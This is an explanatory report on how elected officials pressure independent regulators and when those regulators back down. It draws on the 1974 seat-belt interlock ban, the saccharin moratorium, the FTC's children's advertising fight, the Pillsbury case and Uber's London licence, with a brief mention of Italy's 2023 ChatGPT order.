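# Political pressure on technology regulators: when officials attack an enforcement decision, who backs down, and what it means for AI safety bodies

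## What makes a regulator independent, and what counts as backing down

Most democracies leave much of the enforcement of competition, privacy, financial and product-safety law to independent regulators. An independent regulator is a public body that applies a law to firms, and ministers, presidents and legislators may not direct its decisions in individual cases. Elected officials still attack those decisions. On 2 April 2023 Italy's deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, called the order that had led to ChatGPT going offline in Italy "disproportionate" and "hypocritical", according to iTnews Asia's *Italian minister says country's ban on ChatGPT is excessive*. The data protection authority that issued the order declined to comment.

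When a politician attacks a regulator's decision, the regulator can stand by it or give way, and the politician can stop at an Instagram post or go much further. The evidence on who backs down, and why, covers about fifty years, from an American rule on car seat belts in 1973 to the disputes over AI and social media companies in 2026.

### Independence on paper and in practice

A regulator's formal independence consists of protections written in law, such as fixed terms, limits on dismissal and a separate budget. Its actual independence is how far it decides cases in practice without following politicians' wishes. Actual independence is much harder to measure because it can't be read from the statute.

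Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, used the careers of agency heads as a proxy for regulators' actual independence. They traced 321 chief executives at 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries, and measured how often each agency replaced its head and how often a new head arrived within six months of a change of government. An agency scores low if its head tends to be replaced when the government changes. The raw correlation between this score and the strength of the agency's statute was close to zero (0.03). After controlling for other differences between countries, they found that stronger statutes were associated with more actual independence, but a rise of one standard deviation in formal protection went with an increase of only about 0.2 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.82. The general strength of the rule of law mattered far more. For Greece's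 financial markets regulator to be as independent as Germany's, Greece would have needed a rule of law as strong as Norway's and also one of the strongest regulatory statutes in the sample.

*The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) finds less evidence that statutes matter. Among 16 regulators, it reports no statistically significant link between independence in statute and independence in practice. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority looked more independent than their statutes would suggest, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator looked less so. A sample of 16 could easily miss a modest effect, so the two studies probably don't conflict. Statutes help a little on average but are a poor guide to any one agency's independence. The Regulatory Review's *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* (2016)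 argues that a regulator inside a ministry can even be more independent than one in a separate body.

Turnover figures look the same whether politicians leave a long-serving agency head alone or the head never gives them cause for complaint. Hanretty and Koop checked the biographies of the longest-serving heads in their data and found no sign of obedience. That check does not help with single decisions, because a regulator that never opens a case leaves nothing to check. A regulator practises anticipatory restraint when it decides not to bring a case because it expects political trouble. In *Commission v Germany* (2010), a ruling on who may supervise data protection authorities, the European Court of Justice held that the "mere risk" of political influence breaches the independence that EU law demands, partly because authorities might practise "prior compliance", another term for anticipatory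 restraint.

### The means of pressure

Political pressure is an elected official's attempt to change a regulator's decision. The term does not imply wrongdoing, since many of the means are lawful and some are the ordinary business of a legislature. The table lists the seven that matter, from mildest to strongest. Who can use each one depends on the constitution. The British column describes the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), whose chair and members a minister appoints under the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013, Schedule 4* (2013). The EU column describes national data protection authorities, whose position rests on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Luxembourg authority, the CNPD, reproduces the relevant articles in *Chapter VI*. The entry on dismissal in the American column is new. Since June 2026 the president has been able to dismiss members of the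 Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the competition and consumer regulator, at will, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains.

| Means | United States (presidential) | United Kingdom (parliamentary) | EU data protection authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | President, members of Congress | Ministers, members of parliament | National ministers and members of parliament |
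| Letters and hearings | Committees of Congress | Ministers by letter, select committees by hearing | National parliaments, which may also require reports |
| Policy instructions | President, with dismissal as the threat behind them | Ministers, through a general "strategic steer" | Nobody; members may not take instructions |
| Budget | Congress | Treasury and Parliament | National governments and parliaments, which must provide adequate resources |
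| Appointments | President, with the Senate's consent | A minister | Parliament, government, head of state or an independent body, as national law provides |
| Dismissal | President, at will at the FTC and probably at most similar commissions; only for cause at the Federal Reserve | A minister, for incapacity, misbehaviour or failure to carry out duties | National bodies, only for serious misconduct or loss of the conditions for office |
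| New law | Congress, subject to the president's veto | Parliament, where the government usually has a majority | EU legislators for the common rules, national parliaments for the authority's organisation |

A British minister holds, or can usually obtain, most of the means listed in the second column. In Washington two branches of government share them, and in the EU no single government can rewrite the common rules. A veto player is an actor whose agreement a government needs before it can act. Hanretty and Koop found that regulators in countries with more veto players were more independent in practice.

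Mild forms of pressure get much of their force from the stronger ones. A letter from a committee that sets the regulator's budget carries more weight than one from a backbencher. Timing matters too. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, uses the phrase "pinch points" for the moments when undue influence gets in, such as a budget round, a change of leadership or an election. It also found that only a quarter of the regulators it looked at receive a formal government statement of expectations. Such a statement is about the cleanest way for a government to give general direction, and without one the government has to convey its wishes less visibly.

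Governments can also remove a regulator's head without dismissal, by declining to reappoint them. Such cases were by far the largest group of politically motivated departures in Hanretty and Koop's data. Abel Mateus, chairman of Portugal's competition authority, lost his post this way after rows with ministers over his measures against former state-owned utilities. Politicians also press regulators for more enforcement. The head of Britain's Office of Fair Trading was not reappointed after Labour took power in 1997, and some observers thought the real reason was that he had refused politically inspired demands for more investigations.

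### The arguments for and against

The standard academic case for independent regulators is that they make a government's promises to investors believable. A government that wants private firms to build power stations may promise them fair prices, but once the firms have invested, it can win votes by forcing prices down. Firms that foresee this won't build. The promise becomes believable if a body that never stands for election sets the prices. Consistent with this argument, Gilardi and Maggetti report that statutes give regulators of energy, telecoms and finance more formal independence than regulators of food safety or the environment. But the argument concerns long-lived investment, so it applies only partly to a regulator that decides whether a chatbot is safe for children.

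Martin Stanley, who ran Britain's Competition Commission from 2004 to 2008, makes a broader version of the case in *The Government has Undermined the UK's Principal Competition Authority*, written on ukcivilservant after ministers removed the CMA's chair. He argues that politicians favour decisions that are immediately popular, such as lower prices, but later lead to lost investment and poor service. He says they also avoid decisions that would upset their friends in company boardrooms. He thinks ministers should still answer for schools and hospitals, as the public expects.

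Expertise is another reason, since a specialised agency can build up technical knowledge that a minister's office cannot. A government may also have a stake in the outcome, which makes it a poor judge of a company's compliance. The European Court of Justice pointed out that a regional government might want access to private databases for tax or police purposes, or might go easy on a company that matters to the local economy.

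But it is unclear how much better independent regulators perform, a question Gilardi and Maggetti call largely unanswered. They cite Britain's Financial Services Authority, which was independent on paper and in practice and had more than 2,500 staff, but still drew public blame for failing to prevent the 2008 financial crisis.

One objection to independence is that unelected officials end up deciding questions of value, such as how much privacy people should give up for a useful product, or how many injuries justify taking a popular device off the market. Experts can estimate the injuries, but weighing them against the device's benefits is not a technical matter. The European Court of Justice describes the task of data protection authorities as striking a "fair balance" between private life and the free movement of data, which is a political judgement. Regulators also help write the laws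 they apply. Gilardi and Maggetti report that in the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland, independent regulators played a larger part in drafting the laws in their own field than expert commissions or organised interest groups did.

Germany put this objection to the European judges in 2010. Its regional governments supervised the authorities that police private companies' use of data, and Germany argued that democracy required this supervision because officials who can intervene against citizens must answer to a minister, who answers to a parliament. The American Supreme Court adopted similar reasoning in 2026. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as writing that officials whom the president can remove remain "accountable to the President, and the President to the people". The European judges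 rejected Germany's argument. They agreed that a complete absence of parliamentary influence would be "inconceivable", but held that parliaments already have enough. A parliament can define the authority's powers, appoint its leaders or leave that to the government, and require regular reports, while courts review the authority's decisions.

The democratic objection looks strong against a regulator that sets the standard, but rather weak against one that applies a parliament's standard to a single firm. Few people want a minister to decide which companies the law covers. But legislators often write vague standards, so the regulator sets much of the standard while deciding the case. In February 2024, the House of Lords committee on industry and regulators doubted that British regulators were truly independent of government and that anyone held them properly to account, according to UK Parliament's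 *Urgent reform needed to improve accountability and performance of UK regulators* (2024). It proposed a new office to report to Parliament on their performance.

### Where oversight ends

An American appeals court had to distinguish oversight from interference in a merger case involving flour and cake mix. In 1950 Congress tightened merger law, banning acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The flour miller Pillsbury then bought two competitors, and the FTC brought a case. In December 1953 the commission ruled that its lawyers had shown enough for the case to continue, but that a large combined market share was not sufficient proof by itself, so Pillsbury could present evidence about the wider market.

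The case was still open on 1 June 1955, when a Senate subcommittee questioned the FTC's chairman, Edward Howrey. Senator Estes Kefauver, one of the two legislators the 1950 act is named after, told Howrey he was "shocked and surprised" by the commission's reading of the law. Kefauver went through Pillsbury's market shares and complained about how long the company was taking to present its defence. Howrey announced on the spot that he would withdraw from the case. The Pillsbury name came up more than 100 times across the hearings. In 1960 the commission ordered Pillsbury to sell both businesses. Two of the four commissioners who decided the case had sat beside Howrey in 1955.

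In *Pillsbury Co. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1966), Chief Judge Tuttle threw out the FTC's order and sent the case back. He reasoned that legislators may criticize an agency for its general reading of a statute, even if this raises questions about the agency's independence. But they go too far when an inquiry bears "directly and substantially upon the mental decisional processes" of commissioners in a pending case, because the company then loses its right to a hearing that is fair and looks fair.

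This example is hard because Kefauver had a decent point. He was arguing in public and on the record about what Congress had meant, which is a legislator's job, but the pending case raised the same question. The court ruled against the commission because the hearing had created an appearance of partiality, without finding that it had changed anyone's vote. The senators wanted tougher enforcement, yet their questions caused the commission to lose the order they had been pressing for.

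The ruling protects against political pressure only when politicians demand a harder line and the firm goes to court, because it rests on the firm's right to a fair hearing. When politicians press a regulator to drop a case, the firm has no reason to sue. Oversight can still be distinguished from interference. An official who argues about the law, the priorities or the general performance of a regulator is overseeing it, while one who demands a particular result against a named firm during an open case is interfering. EU law is stricter for data protection authorities. The German regions said that they checked only whether the authorities' decisions were lawful, but they lost because the power to check included the power to cancel and replace those decisions.

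### Two marks for each case

An enforcement action is a regulator's step against a named firm or product, such as a ban, fine, recall, refused licence or blocked merger. When politicians attack one, the outcome should be judged in two ways, one of which is what happened to the decision. The decision *held* if the regulator kept to it. It was *settled on conditions* if the regulator lifted or altered the action because the firm had made changes the regulator asked for. The regulator *backed down* if it withdrew or weakened the action after political pressure without obtaining the change it had demanded. The decision was *overridden* if a legislature or court cancelled it, whatever the regulator wanted.

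The other mark is for what happened to the regulator: *unchanged*, *budget or powers cut*, or *leader removed*. Forced resignations and refusals to reappoint count as "leader removed" where the record ties them to the dispute, because Hanretty and Koop observe that most heads resign before they can be dismissed. If a new head then drops the old head's case, the regulator has also backed down.

If each case received a single mark, a regulator that won its case but lost its chair would count as a plain success, although the next chair would certainly have noticed the loss. Giving up one weak case and keeping its powers would count as a plain failure, even though the regulator may have made a sensible trade. Even a separate mark for the decision needs an explanation. Pillsbury is marked as overridden, which alone would wrongly suggest that the senators got their way.

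"Backed down" also means only that the retreat came after the pressure, not that the pressure caused it, because a regulator's motives are usually not on record. A regulator may change course because the firm complied, new evidence came in, its lawyers expected to lose in court, or the order was temporary from the start. On 12 April 2023, ten days after Salvini's post, the Italian authority, the Garante, announced that it would lift its restriction on ChatGPT. Although the timing suggests a retreat, the announcement, *ChatGPT* (2023), made the change depend on measures that OpenAI, the chatbot's maker, had to carry out, most of them by 30 April. They included steps to keep out children under 13, and the lack of an age check had been one of the authority's original complaints.

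Better evidence that pressure caused a regulator to back down would be a withdrawal with no new facts behind it, officials who describe the pressure on the record, or harsher treatment of a similar firm that drew no political attention. Such evidence is scarce. It is just as easy to miss political influence, since a regulator may have weakened a decision to avoid a fight before standing by it. Cases that a regulator never brought aren't counted at all, so a count of the times regulators backed down will tend to understate political influence.

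## 1973 to 1980: Congress overrules regulators on seat belts, saccharin and children's advertising

A new law is the strongest pressure a legislature can apply, because it works even on a regulator that refuses to change its mind. The US Congress used it against three agencies. In 1974 it outlawed a seat-belt device that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had required in every new car. In 1977 it stopped the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from banning saccharin, an artificial sweetener. In 1980 it removed one of the FTC's two legal grounds for restricting television advertising to children.

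Only the FTC was formally independent. NHTSA belongs to the Department of Transportation, and the FDA then belonged to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, so a president could direct either one through a cabinet secretary. This difference mattered less than one might expect, because limits on dismissal protect a regulator from the president but don't stop Congress from rewriting the law it applies.

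### The car that would not start

NHTSA preferred "passive restraints", such as air bags, which protect people without any action on their part. From January 1972 carmakers had to fit either passive restraints or a warning light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone in front was unbelted. Nearly all chose the buzzer, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a review of belt technology published by the US National Academies. Drivers silenced the buzzer by leaving the belt buckled behind the seat or tying a knot in it.

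When it became clear that passive restraints would come late, NHTSA ordered a stopgap. From 15 August 1973, every 1974-model passenger car had to have an ignition interlock. The engine would start only if the driver and any front-seat passenger had sat down and then either latched their belts or pulled more than four inches of belt out of its stowed position. A belt buckled before the person sat down did not count. People had to do this even to idle the engine or move the car along a driveway.

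NHTSA had tested the interlock in only one study, on rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23 percent of trips in cars with no reminder, on 49 to 51 percent in cars with a buzzer and on 56 percent in cars with the interlock. The difference between the buzzer and the interlock was not statistically significant, and a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car. An insurers' research institute had also found that the buzzer made no detectable difference to belt use in privately owned cars. So the agency had little evidence that the interlock would increase belt use more than the buzzer did, and some reason to expect that people would resent it.

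The interlock worked fairly well at first. Observers at 138 sites in six metropolitan areas found 59 percent of drivers belted in 1974 cars, compared with 28 percent in 1973 cars with the buzzer. NHTSA's own count in 19 cities put the figures at 67 and 28 percent. The advantage shrank as owners disconnected or bypassed the device. Both sets of results came out after Congress had acted.

*When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire* (Roos, 2020) quotes the Yale law professor Jerry Mashaw as saying that Congress received more letters about the interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre", President Nixon's purge of the officials investigating him in October 1973. Mashaw gives no count, but Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* reported that House members, impressed by the volume and vehemence of their mail, voted 339 to 49 to attach a ban on the interlock to a transport spending bill. The trade magazine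 Automotive Fleet, in *air bag or bag of wind*, explained that the House measure, which came from Louis Wyman of New Hampshire, would also have stopped the government from making air bags compulsory. Few members seemed to realise that it went beyond the interlock.

The final law, the *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974*, gave NHTSA 60 days to rewrite its standard. The agency could no longer require an interlock, or a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds after the driver turned the key, or accept either as a way of meeting the standard. Car dealers could disconnect the interlock in a new car if the buyer asked. Congress compromised on air bags. NHTSA could still require them, but it had to submit any such rule to Congress, and the two houses could block it within 60 days through a legislative veto, a resolution that the president could not veto.

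President Gerald Ford signed the law with some enthusiasm. In his *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School bus Safety Amendments* (1974), he called the interlock "intensely unpopular" and an "unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual", but still urged everyone to wear a belt. More than 56,000 people had died on American roads in 1973.

The White House file on the law, *Enrolled Bill S. 355 Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974), includes a letter from the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigators. The board accepted the law as a whole but disliked the section on belts, which it thought would cause a "loss of safety benefit". The Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, recommended that President Ford sign. It described the belt section as the best compromise it could get, and it preferred a veto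 by both houses of Congress to the single-house veto that negotiators had considered. The law took away one of the department's regulatory tools but gave it new powers to hold hearings, issue subpoenas and demand cost figures from carmakers.

The eight-second buzzer that replaced the interlock had no measurable effect on belt use. In 1976 NHTSA had observers at Phoenix airport record 5,429 drivers leaving in rental cars. Lap and shoulder belts were worn by 12.8 percent of drivers without any reminder and 13.1 percent with the eight-second system. The Transportation Research Board could find no empirical basis for the eight-second limit, which stayed in the statute for 38 years. Congress removed it in 2012, according to an amendment note in *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, but kept the ban on requiring an interlock.

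NHTSA returned to passive restraints with a rule in 1977. A national survey the next year found that Americans preferred automatic protection, by two to one, to any policy that forced them to buckle up, whether by technology or by fines. The Reagan administration rescinded the rule, insurance companies sued, and the Supreme Court unanimously ruled in their favor. In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the transportation secretary, issued a rule that phased in automatic protection but would lapse if states covering two-thirds of the population passed laws requiring people to wear belts by April 1989. Carmakers wanted to avoid the cost of air bags, so they lobbied state legislatures hard for belt laws. Not enough states passed laws that met Dole's conditions, so the country ended up with both belt laws and air bags.

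In New York, the first state to pass such a law, officials reported about 70 percent of people wearing belts within a year, close to the interlock's early results in new cars. A $50 fine is surely at least as intrusive as a car that won't start, yet the fines lasted. One reason may be that state legislators had debated and voted for them, while an agency had imposed the interlock after a single pilot study. Still, most Americans drove unbelted for about a decade after the override, and some of them would have worn a belt if their cars had required it.

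In 2004, nearly thirty years after the ban, the Transportation Research Board wrote that NHTSA and the carmakers were both still wary of technology the public might find too intrusive. The 1974 law also required carmakers to repair safety defects for free, which they had mostly done voluntarily before. The law therefore reduced the agency's power over how cars are designed but increased its power to make carmakers fix faulty ones, which it relied on when it investigated Tesla in the 2020s.

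### Saccharin and the Delaney clause

Three years later the FDA provoked a similar reaction by following the law. The Delaney clause, added to food law in 1958, required it to ban any food additive that caused cancer in people or laboratory animals, whatever the dose. The FDA could not weigh the size of the risk or the additive's usefulness. It had banned another sweetener, cyclamate, in 1969, which left saccharin as the only approved artificial sweetener.

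Two animal studies from 1972 had cast suspicion on saccharin. According to the student paper *Let Them Eat Cake?* (1997), the agency found that a third study, from Canada, showed "unequivocally" that saccharin caused bladder tumours in the test animals. The rats' diet was about 5 percent saccharin. Time magazine calculated that a person would have to drink at least 800 cans of diet soda a day to take in as much. Andrew Jacobs, a congressman from Indiana, proposed a label warning that "the Canadians have determined that saccharin is dangerous to your rats' health".

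Mocking the enormous doses given to the rats was a weak argument against the saccharin finding, because small doses can't reveal a small risk. If a substance gives cancer to one consumer in 10,000, an experiment on a hundred rats at the ordinary dose will almost certainly show nothing. Toxicologists therefore raise the dose until an effect appears and then estimate the risk at normal levels. Using this method, the FDA estimated that if every American drank one saccharin-sweetened drink a day for life, the country would have between zero and 1,200 extra cases of bladder cancer a year. The range started at zero because nobody knew whether the result in rats applied to people.

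The FDA announced its plan to ban saccharin in March 1977, and within two weeks shoppers were clearing the shelves. A customer asked a Houston supermarket owner for 1,000 cases of Sweet'N Low, and the only American manufacturer of saccharin ran its plant day and night. Industry had a $1.5 billion diet drink business at stake, but much of the anger came from consumers. In some congressional offices, saccharin accounted for two of every three letters and calls. Members introduced at least half a dozen bills to override the ban or soften the Delaney clause. They were less eager to write a replacement for the clause, and a Senate aide told Time that congressmen dreaded "voting how much cancer is to be allowed in food".

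Congress avoided that vote by passing the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977), which became law on 23 November. For 18 months, the act barred the government from restricting saccharin on the basis of any study it already had, though a new study could still have justified a ban. The act required the health secretary to ask the National Academy of Sciences for two studies, one on saccharin itself and one on how well animal tests predict cancer in people. Every product containing saccharin had to carry a label stating that it had caused cancer in laboratory animals, and shops had to display a notice beside the products. Congress left the Delaney clause unchanged.

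Congress kept renewing the 18-month moratorium, which lasted more than two decades; one renewal ran to May 1997. Meanwhile researchers worked out why the rats had fallen ill. Very high doses of sodium saccharin change a rat's urine so that tiny crystals containing calcium phosphate form in it. The crystals injure the lining of the bladder, and its constant regrowth leads to tumours. Human urine has a different composition, and the crystals do not form in it under ordinary conditions. The FDA formally withdrew its proposed ban in 1991. Congress abolished the shop notice in 1996 and the warning on the product itself in 2000, when the government's National Toxicology Program also took saccharin off its list of likely human carcinogens.

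The saccharin case is the strongest support for the view that a political override can be right. The FDA read the law correctly, but the law led to a bad result because it didn't let the agency weigh risks against benefits. More independence or expertise would not have fixed that, since only Congress could change the law. Congress also acted sensibly by suspending the ban for a limited time, paying for research, telling consumers about the risk in the meantime and leaving the FDA free to act on new evidence.

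The good result was partly luck. In 1977 no member of Congress knew about the crystals in rat urine, and the letters they received were about diet soda. The decision itself looks sound mainly because the FDA's own estimate of the harm included zero. The repeated renewals of the moratorium are harder to defend, because they would have protected a dangerous product just as well as a safe one, and Congress never had to decide what to do if later research found harm. The cancer warning was also hard to remove, and it stayed on products for nine years after the FDA dropped its proposed ban.

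### The "national nanny"

In 1978 the FTC proposed limits on television advertising to children, using its powers against both unfair and deceptive business practices. Tracy Westen, the official in charge, describes the plan in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (2006). It would have banned all television advertising aimed at children too young to understand that advertisements are meant to sell. For children of about eight to eleven, it would have banned advertising of the sugary foods most likely to rot their teeth. Makers of other sugary products would have had to pay for health messages to balance their advertisements.

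Three advocacy groups had petitioned for such a rule, and the head of the FDA had urged the commission to act. Children saw about 20,000 commercials a year, and psychologists told the commission that some three-year-olds thought the characters lived inside the television set. Westen argued that a child who cannot recognise an advertisement is deceived by it, just as an adult is deceived when he mistakes an actor in a white coat for a doctor.

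The FTC's chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had spent 14 years on the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee and thought he understood Congress. In his lecture *Stoning the National Nanny* (1981), he admits that he had expected the project to be fairly safe from political attack and did not believe that sensible senators would side with junk-food advertisers against children. Then, on 1 March 1978, the Washington Post, a liberal newspaper that usually supported the FTC, called the plan "a preposterous intervention" that would make the agency "a great national nanny". Pertschuk had planned to present himself as a defender of the family, but the editorial allowed his opponents to claim that they were defending parents against the government.

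Westen lists the opponents as the cereal, sugar, candy, toy and broadcasting industries, farmers who grew wheat for breakfast cereal, and cigarette companies that feared they would be next. Together they raised $16 million, equal to about a quarter of the FTC's annual budget. Westen later thought it a mistake to put all the remedies into one proposal, because doing so united everyone who objected to any of them. Advertisers also sued to have Pertschuk disqualified for bias, citing a speech he had given about children's television. An appeals court rejected a trial judge's ruling in their favor, but Pertschuk withdrew anyway so that the proceeding would look fair.

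By the autumn of 1979 the dispute had spread to almost everything the FTC was doing. A Senate committee held seven days of hearings at which companies under investigation could air their complaints. The House voted two to one to kill a rule requiring funeral directors to give customers a price list, and its bill would also have ended a pending monopoly case against Sunkist, the citrus cooperative. Pertschuk reports that a committee or a full chamber voted at some point to stop nearly every major FTC action that had upset an industry. Some of those votes became law, and others stopped the action because the commission saw the threat and "itself backed down".

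He is a partisan witness who wrote soon after the fight, but he blames himself as well as the lobbyists. He concedes that the commission proposed rules that were too broad and that he ran it as though it really were independent. He had boasted that Congress would have "to break my arm" before he gave up the children's proceeding, and he had waited almost a year before calling on the members who controlled his budget.

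One of those was Joseph Early of Massachusetts, who asked Pertschuk at a hearing in March 1979 what the FTC had ever done for the people of Worcester, and walked out when he could not answer. Pertschuk's staff sent for three days' worth of the Worcester newspaper and found fifteen advertisements that showed the benefits of FTC actions, such as discounts on Levi's jeans and competing prices for glasses. Pertschuk put them in a long, deferential letter to Early. He also drank green beer at a St Patrick's Day party in the hope of meeting him. A year later Early praised the agency in public, but Pertschuk doubted that any amount of effort of this kind could have won over the majority.

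Publicity did help the FTC. Consumer groups, trade unions and organisations of older people formed a coalition to defend it, and in early 1980 the television programme *60 Minutes* showed film of senators championing one industry after another. Soon afterwards President Jimmy Carter promised to veto any bill that would cripple the agency. On 24 April he summoned the House and Senate negotiators to the White House and went through the bill issue by issue. The senators gave way on most of it, including the Sunkist case and the funeral rule.

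The FTC then ran out of money. The dispute had put its funding at risk, because the appropriations committees had threatened to withhold it until Congress passed a law renewing the agency's mandate. Until that spring, agencies facing a funding gap had put off travel and hiring but kept working, on the assumption that Congress did not want them to close. On 25 April 1980 the attorney general, Benjamin Civiletti, ruled that agencies had to stop work during a funding gap and said he would prosecute deliberate violators, according to *Funding Gaps Jeopardize Federal Government Operations* (1981), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. Days later the FTC became the first agency to shut down under this ruling, according to Nextgov's *That time one agency shut down for one day and changed government* (2025). The closure lasted one day, and newspapers described FTC lawyers packing case files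 into boxes.

Carter signed the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980 on 28 May. The act barred the FTC from making any rule in the children's advertising proceeding, or in a similar one, on the ground that the advertising was unfair. It also cut off money until 1982 for any new rule that would treat commercial advertising as unfair. The children's proceeding could continue on the ground that the advertising was deceptive, once the FTC had published the exact text of a proposed rule. The FTC could study the insurance industry only at the request of a congressional committee, and it could no longer make rules about private product standards.

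Congress also gave itself a legislative veto over every future FTC rule. In his *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980 Statement on Signing H.R. 2313* (1980), Carter called the veto "unwise and unconstitutional" and said he was signing only because the agency's existence was at stake. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld a ruling that struck the veto down as unconstitutional.

The commission closed the children's proceeding in October 1981 without making a rule. Its staff had concluded that children of six and under could not understand the purpose of advertising, but that no workable rule would protect them. Small children rarely watch television alone, which made a ban hard to target. *Advertising to Kids and the FTC* (Beales, 2004) reports that a ban on advertising during programmes where young children made up at least 30 percent of the audience would have affected only one network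 show, *Captain Kangaroo*. At 20 percent it would have covered 24 programmes, most of them on weekend mornings, when young children did only 13 percent of their viewing. Up to 80 percent of the audience for those programmes would have been people the rule was not meant to protect. The sugar proposals had similar problems. A ban based on tooth decay might have covered raisins but not soda, because raisins stick to the teeth and fizzy drinks wash past them.

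Accounts differ on whether the FTC backed down or found that the idea was bad. Pertschuk thinks it backed down, and remarks drily that it was "not surprising" for the staff to discover, after 1980, that no remedy was feasible. Westen writes that the proceeding ended mainly for political reasons, though he concedes that the practical problems were hard and the staff had not solved them. Beales, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau in 2004, thinks the plan was a gross overreach and that skilled lobbying does not explain the scale of the reaction.

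The audience figures favour Beales on the merits, because small children did not watch separately from older viewers, and a different president would not have changed that. But Westen explains what happened more convincingly. Ronald Reagan had won the 1980 election and chosen a new chairman who opposed the rule, and by March 1981 the rule no longer had enough votes. The commission would have dropped the plan even if the staff had found a workable version. The commission could still have based a rule on deception, which Congress had left open, but it gave up that ground without obtaining any change from advertisers. By this report's definition the commission backed down, though the proposal deserved to fail in the form it took.

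### Three overrides compared

| Case | What Congress did | Decision | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock, 1974 | Banned the device and any buzzer over eight seconds | Overridden | Powers cut over restraints, widened over defects and information |
| Saccharin, 1977 | Suspended the ban, ordered studies and warnings | Overridden | Unchanged |
| Children's advertising, 1980 | Removed unfairness as a ground for a rule | Overridden on unfairness, backed down on deception | Powers cut, one-day closure |

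Congress acted openly. Members voted on the record and presidents gave their reasons for signing, so the public knew who was responsible. The agencies had been making rules for whole industries, so most of this was oversight. The 1980 fight was a partial exception because the House also tried to end the pending case against Sunkist, which was interference. Carter objected to this, arguing that the justice system would stop working fairly if powerful interests could turn to politics whenever a legal process went against them.

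His veto threat was the FTC's main protection, as Hanretty and Koop's finding on veto players would suggest. NHTSA had no such protection in 1974, because the president shared the public's dislike of the interlock and the agency's own department advised him to sign the bill. A regulator that angers Congress needs the president's support, which formal independence does not provide.

It also mattered who was angry. Ordinary people wrote to Congress about the interlock and saccharin because both affected them every day. Few parents objected to limits on children's advertising, so most of the pressure in that dispute came from companies and trade associations, and it weakened once television showed the public what was going on. Pertschuk thinks the funeral rule, which took effect in 1984, survived because it was simple, because older people organised to defend it, and because the undertakers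 were a small industry that even the Chamber of Commerce declined to help.

None of the three agency heads lost their job over these disputes. Pertschuk stepped down as chairman when the presidency changed hands, as FTC chairmen normally do. But two of the agencies became more careful. NHTSA avoided devices that force drivers to do things. In 1980 the FTC sent Congress a letter that defined an unfair practice narrowly, as one that causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Congress later wrote this test into law. Beales notes that Congress did not renew the FTC's mandate again until more than a decade after the children's proceeding closed.

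Pertschuk saw the caution first hand and concluded that "there is no such thing as an independent agency". That is too strong, since the FTC kept most of its powers, but his examples show how cautious it had become. By 1981 the commission had found that the health warnings in cigarette advertisements were grossly inadequate and needed replacing, but it hesitated to propose a rule. It had brought no new monopoly case against a farm cooperative and had not asked either committee for permission to resume its insurance studies. None of this required a vote in Congress, so economists and political scientists later had to look for such effects in statistics on the FTC's caseload.

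## 2017 to 2025: Ministers and presidents step in over Uber, e-cigarettes and social media

A prime minister or president who dislikes a regulator's decision can act without a majority in two legislative chambers. Theresa May used television interviews to attack the refusal of Uber's London licence. Donald Trump could shrink a vaping policy because the agency responsible was part of his administration, and he ended a communications regulator's tenure by withdrawing the regulator's nomination for another term.

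### Uber in London

Transport for London (TfL) runs London's public transport and licenses its taxis and minicabs. Under a 1998 act, it must license a minicab operator if it is satisfied that the operator is a "fit and proper person". TfL isn't a strictly independent regulator, because the elected mayor of London chairs it. In 2017 the mayor was Labour's Sadiq Khan, while May led a Conservative government.

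Uber had held a five-year licence since 2012. When it applied for another five years in February 2017, TfL was still investigating several concerns and gave it only four months. The London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor, then voted unanimously that TfL should not renew the licence unless Uber improved its working practices. According to the London Assembly's *Statement* (2017), members were concerned about Uber's effects on its own drivers, rival minicab firms and the black cab trade. A competitor's lost fares have little to do with whether an operator is fit and proper, and Uber's application was still open, so the vote was interference by the same test that applies to May.

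Transport for London (TfL) refused Uber's licence on 22 September 2017. Its *Licensing decision on Uber London Limited* (2017) lists four grounds, which were Uber's approach to drivers' medical certificates, drivers' criminal record checks, reporting serious crimes, and explaining Greyball, software that could stop officials from seeing the full app. Hundreds of thousands of people signed a petition against the decision. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, backed the refusal in *Mayor responds to Uber petition* (2017), insisted that TfL had made it independently, and told Uber's customers to direct their anger at the company.

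The BBC's *Uber ruling puts jobs at risk, says Theresa May* quotes May as saying that Khan had put 40,000 jobs at risk "at a stroke of a pen" and damaged the lives of 3.5 million users. She accepted that Uber had safety concerns to address but called a blanket ban "disproportionate". Her party's annual conference was due to open within days.

The 1998 act let Uber appeal to a magistrates' court within 21 days and keep operating until the appeals were over. *The Queen on the Application of UCG v Westminster Magistrates' Court* (Burnett and Supperstone, 2019) describes how Uber's position changed. In January 2018 it was still disputing TfL's complaints, but by the hearing in June it had accepted that the refusal was justified, reorganised its management and agreed licence conditions with TfL. TfL took a neutral position but questioned Uber's three witnesses. The chief magistrate, Emma Arbuthnot,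 found that Uber had not been fit and proper in September 2017 or in the months that followed, but that it now was. She granted a 15-month licence, long enough for TfL to test the new arrangements.

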